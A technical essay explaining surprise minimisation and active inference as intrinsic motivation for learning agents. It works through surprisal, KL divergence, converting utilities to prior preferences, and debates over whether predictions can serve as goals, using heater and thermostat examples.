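# Surprise minimisation as intrinsic motivation for AI agents, and why it is counter-intuitive to apply

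## What surprise, reward and intrinsic motivation mean

Surprise minimisation is a proposal about what should drive an artificial agent. Most agents that learn by trial and error work towards a reward, a number that scores how good each outcome is, and the agent's builder has to decide what earns it. A surprise-minimising agent instead learns to act so as to keep surprise low, where surprise is a number that measures how improbable the latest observation was under some probability model. The idea comes from theoretical neuroscience, mainly Karl Friston's work, and machine-learning researchers have since built agents on it. In *SMIRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents this way to play Tetris and to keep a simulated humanoid from falling over, without a reward for either task.

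Rewarding an agent for minimising surprise seems odd. Surprise sounds like something a learning machine should have more of, and the best-known intrinsic motivations do reward it. The oddness comes partly from the word "surprise", which has a narrow technical meaning here, but some of it remains once the terms are defined.

### Agents, rewards and drives

An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions. An example is a program that controls the heater in one room. The state is the actual condition of the room, including the temperature of the air and walls and whether a window is open. The program observes only a thermometer that reads cold, mild or hot. At each step it can switch the heater on or off, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose, such as "on after cold, off after hot". *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and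 Barrett, 2026) lets the policy depend on all past actions and observations, so the program could also stop heating if the last three attempts changed nothing.

An explicit reward is a number the agent receives that rates how good an outcome is, using a function the designer chose. Here it might be 1 for every step at which the thermometer reads mild and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust a policy by trial and error to raise the total reward over time, often with later rewards counting for less. The designer's function alone determines which behaviour is rewarded, so if it leaves out the electricity bill, training will not teach the program to use less electricity.

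Intrinsic motivation replaces or supplements that function with a drive that needs no score for the task. The term comes from psychology, and the survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* contrasts an intrinsically motivated student, who does the mathematics homework because it is interesting, with one who does it for the grade. A heater controller has no interests, so for machines the distinction is about where the reward comes from. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* defines an intrinsic reward as a function of the states, actions or events the agent has experienced, independent of prior knowledge about the particular task.

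The best-known form of intrinsic motivation is curiosity, which rewards some kind of surprise. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, describe some methods that reward an agent for errors in its predictions, some that reward it for what it learns, and some that reward it for avoiding surprise. They object that each method commits the agent to one kind of environment in advance. Berseth and colleagues' method rewards avoiding surprise, and they present it as the opposite of the novelty-seeking tradition.

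### Surprise as a number

The surprise of an observation $o$, also known as its surprisal, is

$$-\log p(o),$$

where $p(o)$ is the probability that a model gives to the observation. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. An outcome with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1000 has about 10. A certain outcome has none, and as the probability approaches zero the surprise grows without limit. The logarithm is there so that surprises add up: three heads in a row from a fair coin have probability 1/8 and 3 bits of surprise, one bit per toss. (Papers that use natural logarithms measure the same thing in a different unit.)

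The probability in this formula comes from a model. A reading of "cold" is very surprising under a model that fits July and hardly surprising under one that fits January, even if the thermometer and the room are the same. The distribution used to calculate surprise is called the reference distribution, and surprise is undefined without one. Much of the confusion about the subject starts with the choice of this distribution. Eli Sennesh, commenting on Alexander's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy* (2018), warned that Friston always means surprise under the agent's model of how its observations arise, and that the whole theory fails if the raw frequencies of the sense data are used instead.

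The number measures how improbable an outcome was, not how anyone feels about it. Any given order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about one in $10^{68}$, a surprise of some 226 bits, yet the order dealt rarely surprises anyone. Psychologists treat surprise as an emotion that arises when experience clashes with expectation, but Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, use the word for the conditions that cause the emotion. They also separate surprise from novelty, since something can be unexpected without being new, such as a colleague's face on a beach abroad.

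### One coin, three quantities

Suppose a bent coin lands heads three times in four, and the model has this right. A head then has a surprise of 0.415 bits and a tail has 2 bits. The average over many tosses is

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times 0.415+\tfrac{1}{4}\times 2 \approx 0.81 \text{ bits.}$$

This average is the coin's entropy, the mean surprise of its outcomes under the distribution that produces them. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the most a coin can have, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of zero. Low entropy means that the outcomes are predictable, whether they are good or bad.

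Now score the bent coin with a model that takes it to be fair. Every toss costs 1 bit, so the average goes up from 0.81 to 1. The extra 0.19 bits are the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the coin and the model. If outcomes come from a distribution $d$ and a model $p$ scores them, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,p)=\sum_x d(x)\log\frac{d(x)}{p(x)},$$

$$\text{average surprise}=\text{entropy of } d+\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,p).$$

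The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. An agent's average surprise can therefore be high either because its observations are irregular or because they are regular but differ from what the reference distribution favours.

Surprise is different from Bayesian surprise, which measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs, as the KL divergence of the beliefs after the observation from those before it. Suppose that, instead of being bent, the coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. The chance of heads is still three in four, so a tail still has a surprise of 2 bits. But a tail also proves that the coin is fair, which raises that belief from 1/2 to 1, a Bayesian surprise of 1 bit. A tail from the bent coin has a Bayesian surprise of zero, because there was nothing left to learn about that coin.

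*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares eighteen measures of surprise and proves that an observation's surprisal alone does not determine its Bayesian surprise. (The paper puts the earlier beliefs first in the divergence, which would make the tail's Bayesian surprise infinite in the two-coin case but does not affect the argument.) The two quantities are still related. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* gives a formula in which surprisal is the sum of Bayesian surprise and the uncertainty about the observation that remains after the beliefs are updated. For the tail from the unknown coin, that is 1 + 1 = 2 bits. The second bit remains because a fair coin can land either way, even when its owner knows it is fair.

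*Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (Itti and Baldi, 2009) proposed that data are surprising only if they substantially change an observer's beliefs, however rare the data are. The standard example is television static, retold in *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2016). When static first fills the screen, it has high surprisal because nobody predicted it, and it changes the viewer's beliefs because it reveals a fault. A minute later, the viewer has accepted the fault and learns nothing from further frames, but surprisal stays high because the pixels are still just as unpredictable.

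An agent that receives surprisal as its reward will seek out randomness even when it has nothing to learn from it. Viteri and colleagues proved this for a small machine with an alarm that may or may not ring some day. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between a mode that reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and one that keeps a display of random digits and colours running. The agent already knows the odds of every digit and colour, yet every policy that maximises discounted surprisal picks the display. Reversing the sign of the reward makes the agent avoid the display, again for reasons unrelated to what it could learn.

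Papers use these terms differently. *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (Goldwyn, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses "Bayesian surprise" for plain surprisal, $-\ln p(o)$. From here on, "surprise" means surprisal.

### Why an organism might minimise it

A human body works at about 37 °C and fails if its temperature moves a few degrees either way. Blood sugar, water and oxygen must also stay within narrow ranges. A living person occupies a tiny region of all the states the body's matter could be in, and keeps returning to it by shivering, drinking or putting on a coat. Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, described this in terms of probability. The states typical of a living organism are probable for an organism of that kind, and the states that kill it are improbable, so an organism that lasts must keep its average surprise low. *Answering Schrödinger's question*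 moves from survival, the distant requirement, to avoiding surprise, the immediate one.

There is a practical obstacle. An organism, or a robot, does not see the causes of its observations. To find $p(o)$ it would have to add up the probabilities of every hidden state $s$ that could have produced $o$, and for any realistic model that sum is far too large. Friston's way round it is to minimise another quantity, free energy, which the agent can compute. (Statisticians had borrowed the name from physics, and the quantity is not an amount of heat or work.) The agent needs a model $p(o,s)$ of how states and observations occur together, and a current belief $q(s)$ about the hidden state. Free energy $F$ is then never smaller than surprise, and the proof takes three lines:

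$$F=\sum_s q(s)\log\frac{q(s)}{p(o,s)}$$

$$\phantom{F}=\sum_s q(s)\log\frac{q(s)}{p(s\mid o)}-\log p(o)$$

$$\phantom{F}=\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big)-\log p(o)\;\ge\;-\log p(o).$$

The second line splits $p(o,s)$ into $p(s\mid o)\,p(o)$, and the third follows because a KL divergence cannot be negative. The gap between free energy and surprise is the KL divergence between the agent's beliefs about $s$ and the posterior $p(s\mid o)$, which is what it should believe given the observation.

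When the unknown coin lands heads, the surprise is 0.415 bits. An agent that keeps its even odds between "fair" and "two-headed" then has a free energy of 0.5 bits. If it moves to the correct belief, two to one in favour of "two-headed", free energy drops to 0.415 bits. No further change of belief can lower it, because the head has already happened and its probability under the model was 3/4. To get a lower value next time, the agent would have to bring about a more probable observation. Friston's framework, active inference, treats changing beliefs (perception) and changing observations (action) as two ways of lowering free energy.

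### Where the expectations come from

What the reference distribution contains for an organism is still unsettled, and less obvious than the temperature example suggests. In *The lure of free energy*, Schwarz reconstructs the biological argument as the claim that each organism aims for the states that are common among organisms of its kind, but objects that common states are not the same as desirable ones. Many insects have thousands of offspring, nearly all of which die very young, but insects do not try to die young. Mating can be extremely rare, yet animals go to great lengths for it.

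Defenders of the principle can define surprise relative to prior beliefs instead of frequencies, as *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* does. These beliefs may come from experience or be innate, like an aversion to dehydration produced by natural selection. This accounts for the insects, but the beliefs then encode what helped ancestors to survive and breed, so they explain more of what an animal does than the rule "minimise surprise" does.

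A machine has no ancestors to inherit expectations from, so its expectations can come from a designer, who fixes a reference distribution in advance, or from its own history, in which case the distribution changes with experience. Goldwyn and colleagues specify a distribution over the outcomes their agent is to prefer, while Berseth and colleagues fit the distribution to the states their agent has visited so far in the current episode.

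A fixed reference distribution and a learned one produce different agents. Suppose one version of the heater controller has a fixed distribution that gives "mild" a probability of 0.9. The other learns its distribution by counting how often each of the three readings has occurred, adding one to each count, and dividing by the new total. Both start in an unheated room and read "cold" nine times in a row.

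| Next reading | Surprise, fixed reference | Surprise, learned reference |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 4.32 bits | 0.26 bits |
| Mild | 0.15 bits | 3.58 bits |
| Hot | 4.32 bits | 3.58 bits |

The first controller's best action is to turn the heater on. For the second, warmth is now surprising, so its best next action is to leave the heater off.

The equation for average surprise explains the difference. With a fixed reference, both terms matter, so the readings have to be regular and also have to be the ones the designer made probable. That agent effectively has a goal, and "intrinsic" fits it only loosely, because the designer chose the distribution to reflect what they wanted. With a learned reference, the model follows the agent's own behaviour, so the KL term shrinks as the model catches up. That leaves the entropy, which is the same for a room that is always cold as for one that is always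 mild. If the cold room were draughty and its readings jumped about, the second controller could, over a longer run, accept a few surprising readings in order to reach a steadier temperature. It would then heat the room only to make the readings steadier, and a constant temperature below freezing would serve equally well.

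## How a goal is restated as a prediction

In active inference, a designer gives an agent a goal by specifying that the agent expects the desired outcome, as in the heater controller with the fixed reference distribution. The distribution that holds these expectations is called the agent's prior preferences. A reinforcement-learning designer would instead specify that the outcome is good.

Goals and predictions can be translated exactly into each other, although this seems to confuse wanting an outcome with expecting it, since people expect plenty of outcomes they dislike. The translation makes the oddities of prior preferences much easier to judge.

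### From utilities to surprises

Let $u(o)$ be the utility of an outcome $o$, a number for how much the designer values it. The task is to find a distribution $p^*$ under which better outcomes are less surprising. The simplest requirement is that each extra unit of utility lowers surprise by one unit:

$$-\ln p^*(o)=c-u(o).$$

Solving for the probability gives $p^*(o)=e^{-c}e^{u(o)}$. Probabilities have to sum to 1, and this leaves only one possible value for the constant, $c=\ln\sum_{o'}e^{u(o')}$. So

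$$p^*(o)=\frac{e^{u(o)}}{\sum_{o'}e^{u(o')}},$$

a formula that machine-learning researchers know as the softmax.

For example, suppose a room can be warm, cool or cold, with utilities 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these utilities are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. The constant $c$ is the natural logarithm of that sum, 2.408. Natural logarithms give surprise in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

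| Outcome | Utility | Probability under $p^*$ | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 2 | 0.665 | 0.408 nats |
| Cool | 1 | 0.245 | 1.408 nats |
| Cold | 0 | 0.090 | 2.408 nats |

Surprise is always 2.408 minus the utility. Adding 10 to every utility would not change the probabilities, because the extra factor cancels in the fraction.

A prediction can also be translated back into a goal. Any distribution $p^*(o)$ without zeros defines a utility function, $u(o)=\ln p^*(o)$, so a designer who writes down probabilities has chosen utilities whether or not they meant to. The earlier controller gave "mild" a probability of 0.9 and "cold" and "hot" 0.05 each, which makes a mild reading $\ln(0.9/0.05)=2.89$ units better than a cold one, and cold and hot equally bad.

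Actions rarely have certain results, so the translation has to work for gambles too. If an action leads to outcomes with distribution $d$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_d[-\ln p^*(o)]=c-\mathbb{E}_d[u(o)].$$

The constant is the same for every action, so an agent that minimises expected surprise ranks its actions in the same order as one that maximises expected utility.

Ranking the outcomes correctly is not enough to give the agent the intended preferences between gambles. Suppose the designer ignores the formula and picks probabilities of 0.6 for warm, 0.3 for cool and 0.1 for cold. Warm is still the least surprising outcome and cold the most. The intended utilities make an even gamble between warm and cold exactly as good as a room that is certain to be cool, but the gamble now has an expected surprise of 1.41 nats, against 1.20 for the cool room, so the designer has accidentally made the agent averse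 to the gamble.

Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, proved that the reward for an event must be a positive multiple of its log probability if rewards meet three conditions. Rewards must be real numbers. They must add up, so that the reward for a coffee and a croissant is the reward for the coffee plus the reward for the croissant given the coffee. Finally, one event must have a higher reward than another exactly when it is more probable. Ortega and Braun therefore describe rewards as "negative surprise values".

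The last condition assumes that desirability and probability are linked, and the theorem determines only the form of the link. Ortega and Braun justify this assumption by arguing that an agent should act to make the histories it desires more probable. This fairly describes an agent that succeeds, but it gives no reason to think that an agent's wishes are good forecasts.

### The same step in terms of code length

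John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, reached the same translation by starting from data compression. A good code uses short strings for common messages, as Morse code uses a single dot for E and four symbols for Q. Given a probability model, the best possible code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for an outcome of probability $p$, so an outcome's surprise in bits is also the length of its description.

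Wentworth gives the example of a code designed for a world that probably contains a finished house. In that code, a house has a shorter description than a pile of lumber, so turning the lumber into a house shortens the description of the world. Every utility function has a code of this kind, built from $p^*$, for which maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the expected number of bits. The proof is the softmax calculation above.

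Wentworth deliberately uses a code based on a model that is wrong about the building site, which at the start has only lumber on it. The description length depends on two distributions. The first gives the probabilities of what will actually happen if the builder acts in a certain way, and the second gives the probabilities for which the code is optimal. Only the first is a forecast, and $p^*$ corresponds to the second. An agent that plans with prior preferences likewise needs a separate forecast of what each action will lead to, which it scores against $p^*$. "Expected" in "expected outcome" is therefore a technical label, and much of the apparent paradox disappears once the two distributions have separate names.

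Daniel Kokotajlo raised a difficulty in the comments on Wentworth's post. A description cannot be shorter than zero bits, so a bit-minimiser always has a best possible outcome, but someone who wants as many paperclips as possible does not. Wentworth answered that in such cases the exponentials sum to infinity and no normalised $p^*$ exists, but the differences in code length between outcomes remain finite, so an agent can drop the infinite constant and compare the differences. This preserves the ranking of outcomes but gives up the probabilities, so the restated goal is no longer an expectation in any sense, only the utility function with its sign reversed. The problem does not arise for a room with three possible temperatures, or for any other finite list of outcomes.

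Wentworth suspected that Friston had already said all this. Another commenter, mattmacdermott, confirmed that Friston often constructs prior preferences by writing down utilities and taking their softmax, as with a simulated rat in a T-shaped maze.

### Matching the preferred distribution

So far, restating the goal has changed nothing about the agent's behaviour. Active inference papers often use a different score, however. They ask the agent to make its distribution of outcomes match $p^*$, with the KL divergence as the measure of mismatch. Rearranging the equation for average surprise gives

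$$\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,p^*)=\text{expected surprise}-\text{entropy of } d = c-\mathbb{E}_d[u(o)]-H(d),$$

where $H(d)$ is the entropy of the outcomes. The new term at the end gives the agent credit for making its own future unpredictable.

Here are five things the agent might do to the room, in order of expected utility. The second is a lottery with the same probabilities as $p^*$.

| Action | Expected utility | Expected surprise | Entropy | KL divergence |
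|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm for certain | 2 | 0.408 | 0 | 0.408 |
| Lottery matching $p^*$ | 1.575 | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0 |
| Warm or cool, even odds | 1.5 | 0.908 | 0.693 | 0.215 |
| Cool for certain | 1 | 1.408 | 0 | 1.408 |
| Warm or cold, even odds | 1 | 1.408 | 0.693 | 0.715 |

An agent that minimises expected surprise keeps the room warm. One that minimises KL divergence picks the lottery because its divergence is zero, even though it leaves the room cool about one time in four and cold about one time in eleven. This agent would even prefer a coin toss between warm and cool to certain warmth, which is strange given that the designer simply wanted a warm room.

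Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, call the two rules the evidence objective and the divergence objective. In a numerical illustration they used a preferred distribution with two humps, one centred on 1 and the other on 4, and let each rule shape the predicted outcomes. Under the evidence objective the predictions collapsed into a very thin spike at the highest point of the preferred distribution. Under the divergence objective they reproduced both humps almost perfectly. The entropy term is also the source of the information-seeking behaviour that gives the paper its title, so the taste for lotteries and the taste for exploration have the same origin. (The paper's formula for turning rewards into probabilities has a minus sign in front of the reward. This must be a slip, since the text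 makes the best-rewarded observation the most desired.)

The two rules coincide when $p^*$ puts nearly all its probability on one outcome. The designer can arrange this by multiplying the utilities by a number $\alpha$ before taking the exponential. Ortega and Braun call $1/\alpha$ the temperature, by analogy with physics. With $\alpha=5$, the probability of warmth rises from 0.665 to 0.993, and certain warmth has a KL divergence of only 0.007. The coin toss between warm and cool now has a divergence of 1.81, so the agent no longer chooses it. The agent switches from the coin toss to certain warmth when $\alpha$ passes 1.39.

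Changing $\alpha$ does not change which action is best for an agent that maximises expected utility or minimises expected surprise, because utilities of 10, 5 and 0 express the same preferences as 2, 1 and 0. However, it may reverse the choice of a KL-matching agent. The designer of a KL-matching agent therefore has to decide how sharp the preferences are as well as what they are, because the original utilities don't determine the sharpness.

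The KL-matching agent's behaviour also depends on how the thermometer divides up the outcomes. Suppose the thermometer distinguishes twenty degrees of cold, each with utility 0. The sum of exponentials rises to 30.1, so the twenty cold readings together get 0.664 of the probability and warm gets 0.245. A lottery that matches this $p^*$ leaves the room cold two times in three. The expected-surprise agent still chooses certain warmth, because warm remains the least surprising outcome and its 2-nat advantage over any cold reading is unchanged. A designer who notices the effect can correct for it in a KL-matching agent by dividing the probability of "cold" among the twenty readings.

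Wentworth describes how to make the two rules agree again by counting more things as part of the outcome. In the room example, suppose a wheel determines the lottery's result and spins whatever the agent does, and the agent decides only whether to connect the heater to it. Suppose also that the outcome includes both the temperature and the wheel's result, and that the agent has no preference about the wheel's result. The entropy is then 0.832 nats either way, so the agent gains no entropy by connecting the heater. The KL divergence becomes 0.674 for certain warmth and 1.099 for the lottery, so the agent prefers certain warmth by exactly its advantage in expected utility. This construction is legitimate, but it makes a KL-matching agent's preference for lotteries depend on which random events its designer included in the outcome.

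People may also prefer having more possible outcomes. In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) asked 20 students to fast for at least three and a half hours and then choose 300 times between two lotteries for snacks. Each lottery contained one to four different snacks, all equally likely, and the students knew that they would receive a prize from one of their choices at the end. In half of the trials, the two lotteries had similar expected utilities, based on the student's own ratings, but different numbers of possible snacks. In those trials, an expected-utility maximiser should choose more or less at random, while a KL matcher should choose the lottery with more possible snacks.

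Expected utility and entropy both helped predict the choices, and 16 of the 20 students leaned towards higher entropy. In trials where a KL-matching model predicted a clear preference and an expected-utility model did not, 75% of choices followed the KL model. The researchers had fitted both models to these same students' choices, so this is weaker evidence than correctly predicting new choices would be. In a second experiment, which used patches of colour instead of snacks, the 19 participants also tended to choose the option with more colours.

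The paper calls this surprise minimisation, but the students accepted a higher average surprise about which snack they would get, as the researchers acknowledge when they discuss the "apparent paradox". The experiment supports KL matching, or at least a taste for variety. It cannot easily distinguish between the two, because a person who likes having several possible snacks would choose in the same way. Schwartenbeck and colleagues grant that a utility model with a bonus for entropy could also explain the result, but argue that the KL version predicts the bonus without a special assumption. Millidge and colleagues make a similar argument about probability matching, the habit of choosing an option that pays off 10% of the time on about 10% of occasions, when always choosing the one that pays off 90% of the time would earn more.

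### How designers set prior preferences

Someone has to specify the distribution. If the task already has a reward, they can convert it with the softmax, or treat the reward as another observation and give high rewards a high probability. They can also specify the desired outcome directly. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) found that researchers had paid very little attention to how this choice affects an agent, and compared four ways of making it.

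The researchers tested the agents on a three-by-three grid with no obstacles. Each episode lasted five time steps, and the agent had to get from the top left corner to the bottom right. It could see where it was but had to learn what its four actions did. At the start of an episode it considered all 256 sequences of four moves, only six of which lead to the goal (two moves right and two down, in any order). The researchers trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

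The agents differed in whether their preferences were hard or soft and in whether they used goal shaping. A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on one tile, while a soft one spreads it out, giving more to tiles nearer the target. With goal shaping, the designer supplies a separate distribution for each time step, which in effect marks out a route through intermediate tiles. Without it, the agent compares every step with the final goal.

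| Preferences | Result over 200 episodes |
|---|---|
| Hard, with goal shaping | All ten agents succeed in every episode from the eighth onwards |
| Soft, with goal shaping | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even after the 17th episode |
| Soft, without goal shaping | Sharp drop near episode 50, then at least 60% succeed in most episodes; at the goal 15% of the time |
| Hard, without goal shaping | Similar, with a smaller drop near episode 50; at the goal 14.2% of the time |

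Reaching the goal takes four moves, so an agent can be there for at most one time step in five. If the last two percentages count time steps, as they appear to, they correspond to success in roughly 75% and 71% of episodes. With ten agents of each kind, the difference between soft and hard goal shaping is too small to mean much. Goal shaping clearly helped, which is unsurprising because the designer had done most of the planning. However, the shaped agents settled on one route and learned less about the rest of the grid, whereas the unshaped agents eventually discovered all six routes and might cope better if one were blocked.

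In the setback near episode 50, agents without goal shaping came to rate some plans that miss the goal above plans that reach it. Torresan and colleagues trace this to the KL term in the planning score. To illustrate, suppose a hard preference gives the goal tile a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01. The KL divergence is 0.08 nats if the agent is certain it will be on the goal, and 4.61 nats if it is certain it will be on a particular wrong tile. If the agent has no idea which of the nine tiles it will be on, the figure is only 1.91 nats, because the entropy of its prediction lowers the divergence and so improves the plan's score.

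A familiar route to the goal crosses three wrong tiles before the last step, for a total of $3\times4.61+0.08=13.9$. A plan the agent has hardly ever tried, which it predicts could lead to any tile at each step, totals $4\times1.91=7.6$. The agent therefore prefers the unfamiliar plan, which has the lower total, to the route that reaches the goal. Expected surprise would rank the plans correctly, with 13.9 for the familiar route and 16.4 for the unfamiliar plan.

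Two other parts of the design limited the damage. The agents' scores for plans also included a term that penalised these uncertain plans. The agents then chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that recommended it, rather than following the plan with the best score, and the six good plans together usually outweighed the bad ones. Torresan and colleagues also see some benefit in the effect, because it pushes an agent to try plans it knows little about. Still, a designer who wrote "the goal tile is expected" would be very unlikely to foresee this effect.

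Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying prior preferences amounts to designing a reward function. Hard and soft preferences correspond to sparse and dense rewards, and goal shaping corresponds to reward shaping, the practice of rewarding intermediate steps. Other researchers have proved that, under certain conditions, the resulting plans also maximise reward. A commenter on *The Way You Go Depends A Good Deal On Where You Want To Get* argues that preferences are still easier to write, because the designer only has to name one desired observation, such as what a robot would see from its destination, instead of valuing every state. But a reward of 1 at the destination and 0 everywhere else is just as short. Both approaches treat all other outcomes as equally bad, so a robot one step from its destination scores the same as one that hasn't moved.

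### Whether a thermostat predicts anything

Even if a goal can be faithfully restated as a prediction, Steven Byrnes (2023) argues in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* that thinking in terms of predictions usually gets in the way. His first example is an old-fashioned thermostat, in which a metal coil moves with the temperature and switches on a heater past a certain point. An engineer would call this a feedback controller. In the language of active inference, the thermostat "predicts" that the room will stay at a constant temperature, and the heater makes the prediction come true.

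Byrnes then asks what would happen in three cases: the coil is a bit sticky, two thermostats control the same heater (which runs either only when both call for heat or when either does), or the heater can turn on only once an hour. He does not give the answers, because he expects anyone who thinks of the device as a controller to find them easily. A sticky coil reacts late in both directions, so the temperature swings more widely. If two thermostats in the same room are set to 18 °C and 20 °C, the heater holds the room near 18 °C when both must call for heat and near 20 °C when either is enough. With the hourly limit, the room can get quite cold before the heater can turn on again.

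The prediction story is little help in answering these questions. If two thermostats "predict" different temperatures, which one comes true depends on the wiring, not the predictions, so one has to analyse the controller anyway. With the hourly limit, the story can even lead to a wrong answer. An agent that planned to avoid surprising temperatures might start the heater while the room was still warm enough, if it would otherwise miss its chance for an hour. A thermostat does not plan, so it would wait for the room to cool.

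Byrnes's second example is a lizard that moves to warm places when it feels cold and to cool places when it feels hot. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that its brain runs a reinforcement-learning algorithm whose reward is the outside temperature when the lizard is cold and minus that temperature when it is hot. One could also describe the lizard as predicting a constant body temperature and acting to fulfil the prediction, but Byrnes thinks this adds confusion and no insight. He says he once designed an unusually complicated control system without using active inference, and that none of the many control engineers he has worked with ever mentioned active inference as useful. This evidence is anecdotal, as he more or less admits, but it comes from the people one would expect to benefit from it.

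Both examples rest on a distinction between explicit and implicit prediction. A weather-forecasting computer predicts explicitly because it produces a signal now that is optimised to approximate a different signal later. A thermostat does not, and Byrnes argues that the word "prediction" loses nearly all its meaning if it covers both. Some researchers who work with Friston's theory draw a similar line. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) discusses the Watt governor, a device with spinning weights that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, and concludes that an observer can describe it as *being* a model of its environment but that it does not *have* one. Brains that generate predictions of their sensory input and correct the errors do have one. The paper also suggests testing whether a system has a model by checking whether that assumption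 leads to new, testable predictions about the system.

In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023), Roman Leventov argues that control theory suits systems that engineers have designed, but gives a very incomplete picture of systems that grow or learn, such as brains and large neural networks. He sees no more reason to impose a reinforcement-learning algorithm on the lizard than an active inference one, and thinks scientists should find out which predicts its behaviour better. If there is a default, he thinks it should be active inference, because it is more general and includes reinforcement learning as a limiting case. He also objects that Byrnes never defines explicit and implicit prediction.

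Byrnes has the stronger argument about his own examples. He did define explicit prediction, in the passage about the weather computer, and he stipulated how the lizard's brain works, so there is no open question about which algorithm it uses. The generality of active inference doesn't help with a thermostat either. The translation shows that an agent that only minimises expected surprise under a fixed $p^*$ is a utility maximiser. Anything active inference adds must come from its other terms, such as those for entropy and information, and these play no role in a thermostat's metal coil.

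Leventov's point about real animals is fair, however, because nobody knows what algorithm a lizard's brain runs. When a system's workings are unknown, a general description may be the only one available, and a theory that includes both reward and information-seeking could then fit better than one with reward alone. But that has to be shown case by case, and the evidence here goes little further than the snack experiment.

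A commenter on Leventov's reply asked why the goal should not simply be a utility function, since turning it into a probability distribution seemed only to reshuffle terms. Leventov answered that real agents' goals are almost never sharp, so a distribution is a natural way to express them. This does not answer the objection, because utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for a warm, cool and cold room are not sharp either, and they contain all the information in $p^*$. A distribution matters in practice only when the agent tries to match it, and the designer then has to want the lotteries over outcomes as well.

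Scott Alexander's more basic complaint is that "you naturally predict that you will be a comfortable temperature" fits no reasonable meaning of "predict" when you are standing in the cold. *The Way You Go Depends A Good Deal On Where You Want To Get* defends the phrase by treating the prediction as one about the near future that takes into account what the person is about to do. Someone who decides to go indoors can correctly believe that they are cold now and will soon be warm, and the prediction is self-fulfilling because they act on it. This works for someone who can get indoors, but someone locked out for the night wants to be warm just as much without expecting to be.

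## Why the agent acts instead of changing its prediction

A thirsty agent that expects to be drinking water but isn't can remove the mismatch by drinking or by no longer expecting to drink. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.9 to drinking and 0.1 to not drinking. While it isn't drinking, its observation has a surprise of 3.32 bits. Fetching water and drinking it lowers the surprise to 0.15 bits. Swapping the two probabilities also lowers it to 0.15 bits, with much less work.

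Active inference belongs to predictive processing, a family of theories in which the mind works by reducing the errors in its predictions. In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) present the question of why an agent acts instead of changing its prediction as a puzzle for these theories. The usual explanation of why someone drinks is that they want to quench their thirst and believe water will do it. Predictive processing replaces this desire and belief with a single state. In the philosopher Andy Clark's version, wanting a glass of water now amounts to predicting that one is drinking it now. This prediction produces errors, which go away once one drinks.

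Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit". When a belief doesn't match the world, the belief should change, whereas an unmet desire is a reason to change the world. If a prediction serves as both a belief and a desire, the agent can reduce a mismatch by changing either the prediction or the world, and the aim of reducing the mismatch doesn't determine which. Suppose an agent predicts a room temperature of 20 °C while the room is at 10 °C, and it heats the room while also lowering its prediction. If both change equally fast, they meet at 15 °C. If the prediction changes three times as fast, they meet at 12.5 °C. The error ends at zero in both cases, so an explanation of why the agent acts has to include why the prediction stays fixed while the room changes.

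### Predictions that evidence cannot change

The simplest explanation is that the agent cannot revise some predictions, so it can only remove the error by acting. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) describes a 2009 simulation by Friston and colleagues in which, roughly, an agent first experienced the correct sequence of movements without being able to intervene. Once it could act, it made its observations match the sequence it had learned to expect.

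The fixed prediction is harder to identify in a person. Sun and Firestone note that "I won't die of thirst" is too vague to imply any particular action. "I drink water when I'm thirsty" is specific enough, but the philosopher Colin Klein points out that thirsty people don't drink when they learn that the water is unsafe, or when they are keeping a religious fast or staging a hunger strike. They seem to have revised the prediction that evidence was not supposed to change.

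One could add exceptions to the prediction for these cases, but it is unclear how the agent would acquire them. It can't learn them if evidence can't change the prediction, and they can't all be innate, because people have to learn the rules of a fast. Sun and Firestone add that a prediction with enough exceptions only describes behaviour after the fact and no longer explains it.

Klein later turned the counter-examples into a dilemma, which Junker and colleagues set out. A prediction has to resist evidence to produce action, but it has to respond to evidence for the agent to learn that an action is no longer worth taking. A special rule could allow revision only when the tap water is contaminated. But that wouldn't be ordinary Bayesian updating, because a Bayesian agent would also treat going thirsty for a long time without drinking as evidence that it doesn't drink when thirsty. The agent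 would also need such a rule for every situation it might meet. An agent with desires as well as beliefs could just come to want tap water less.

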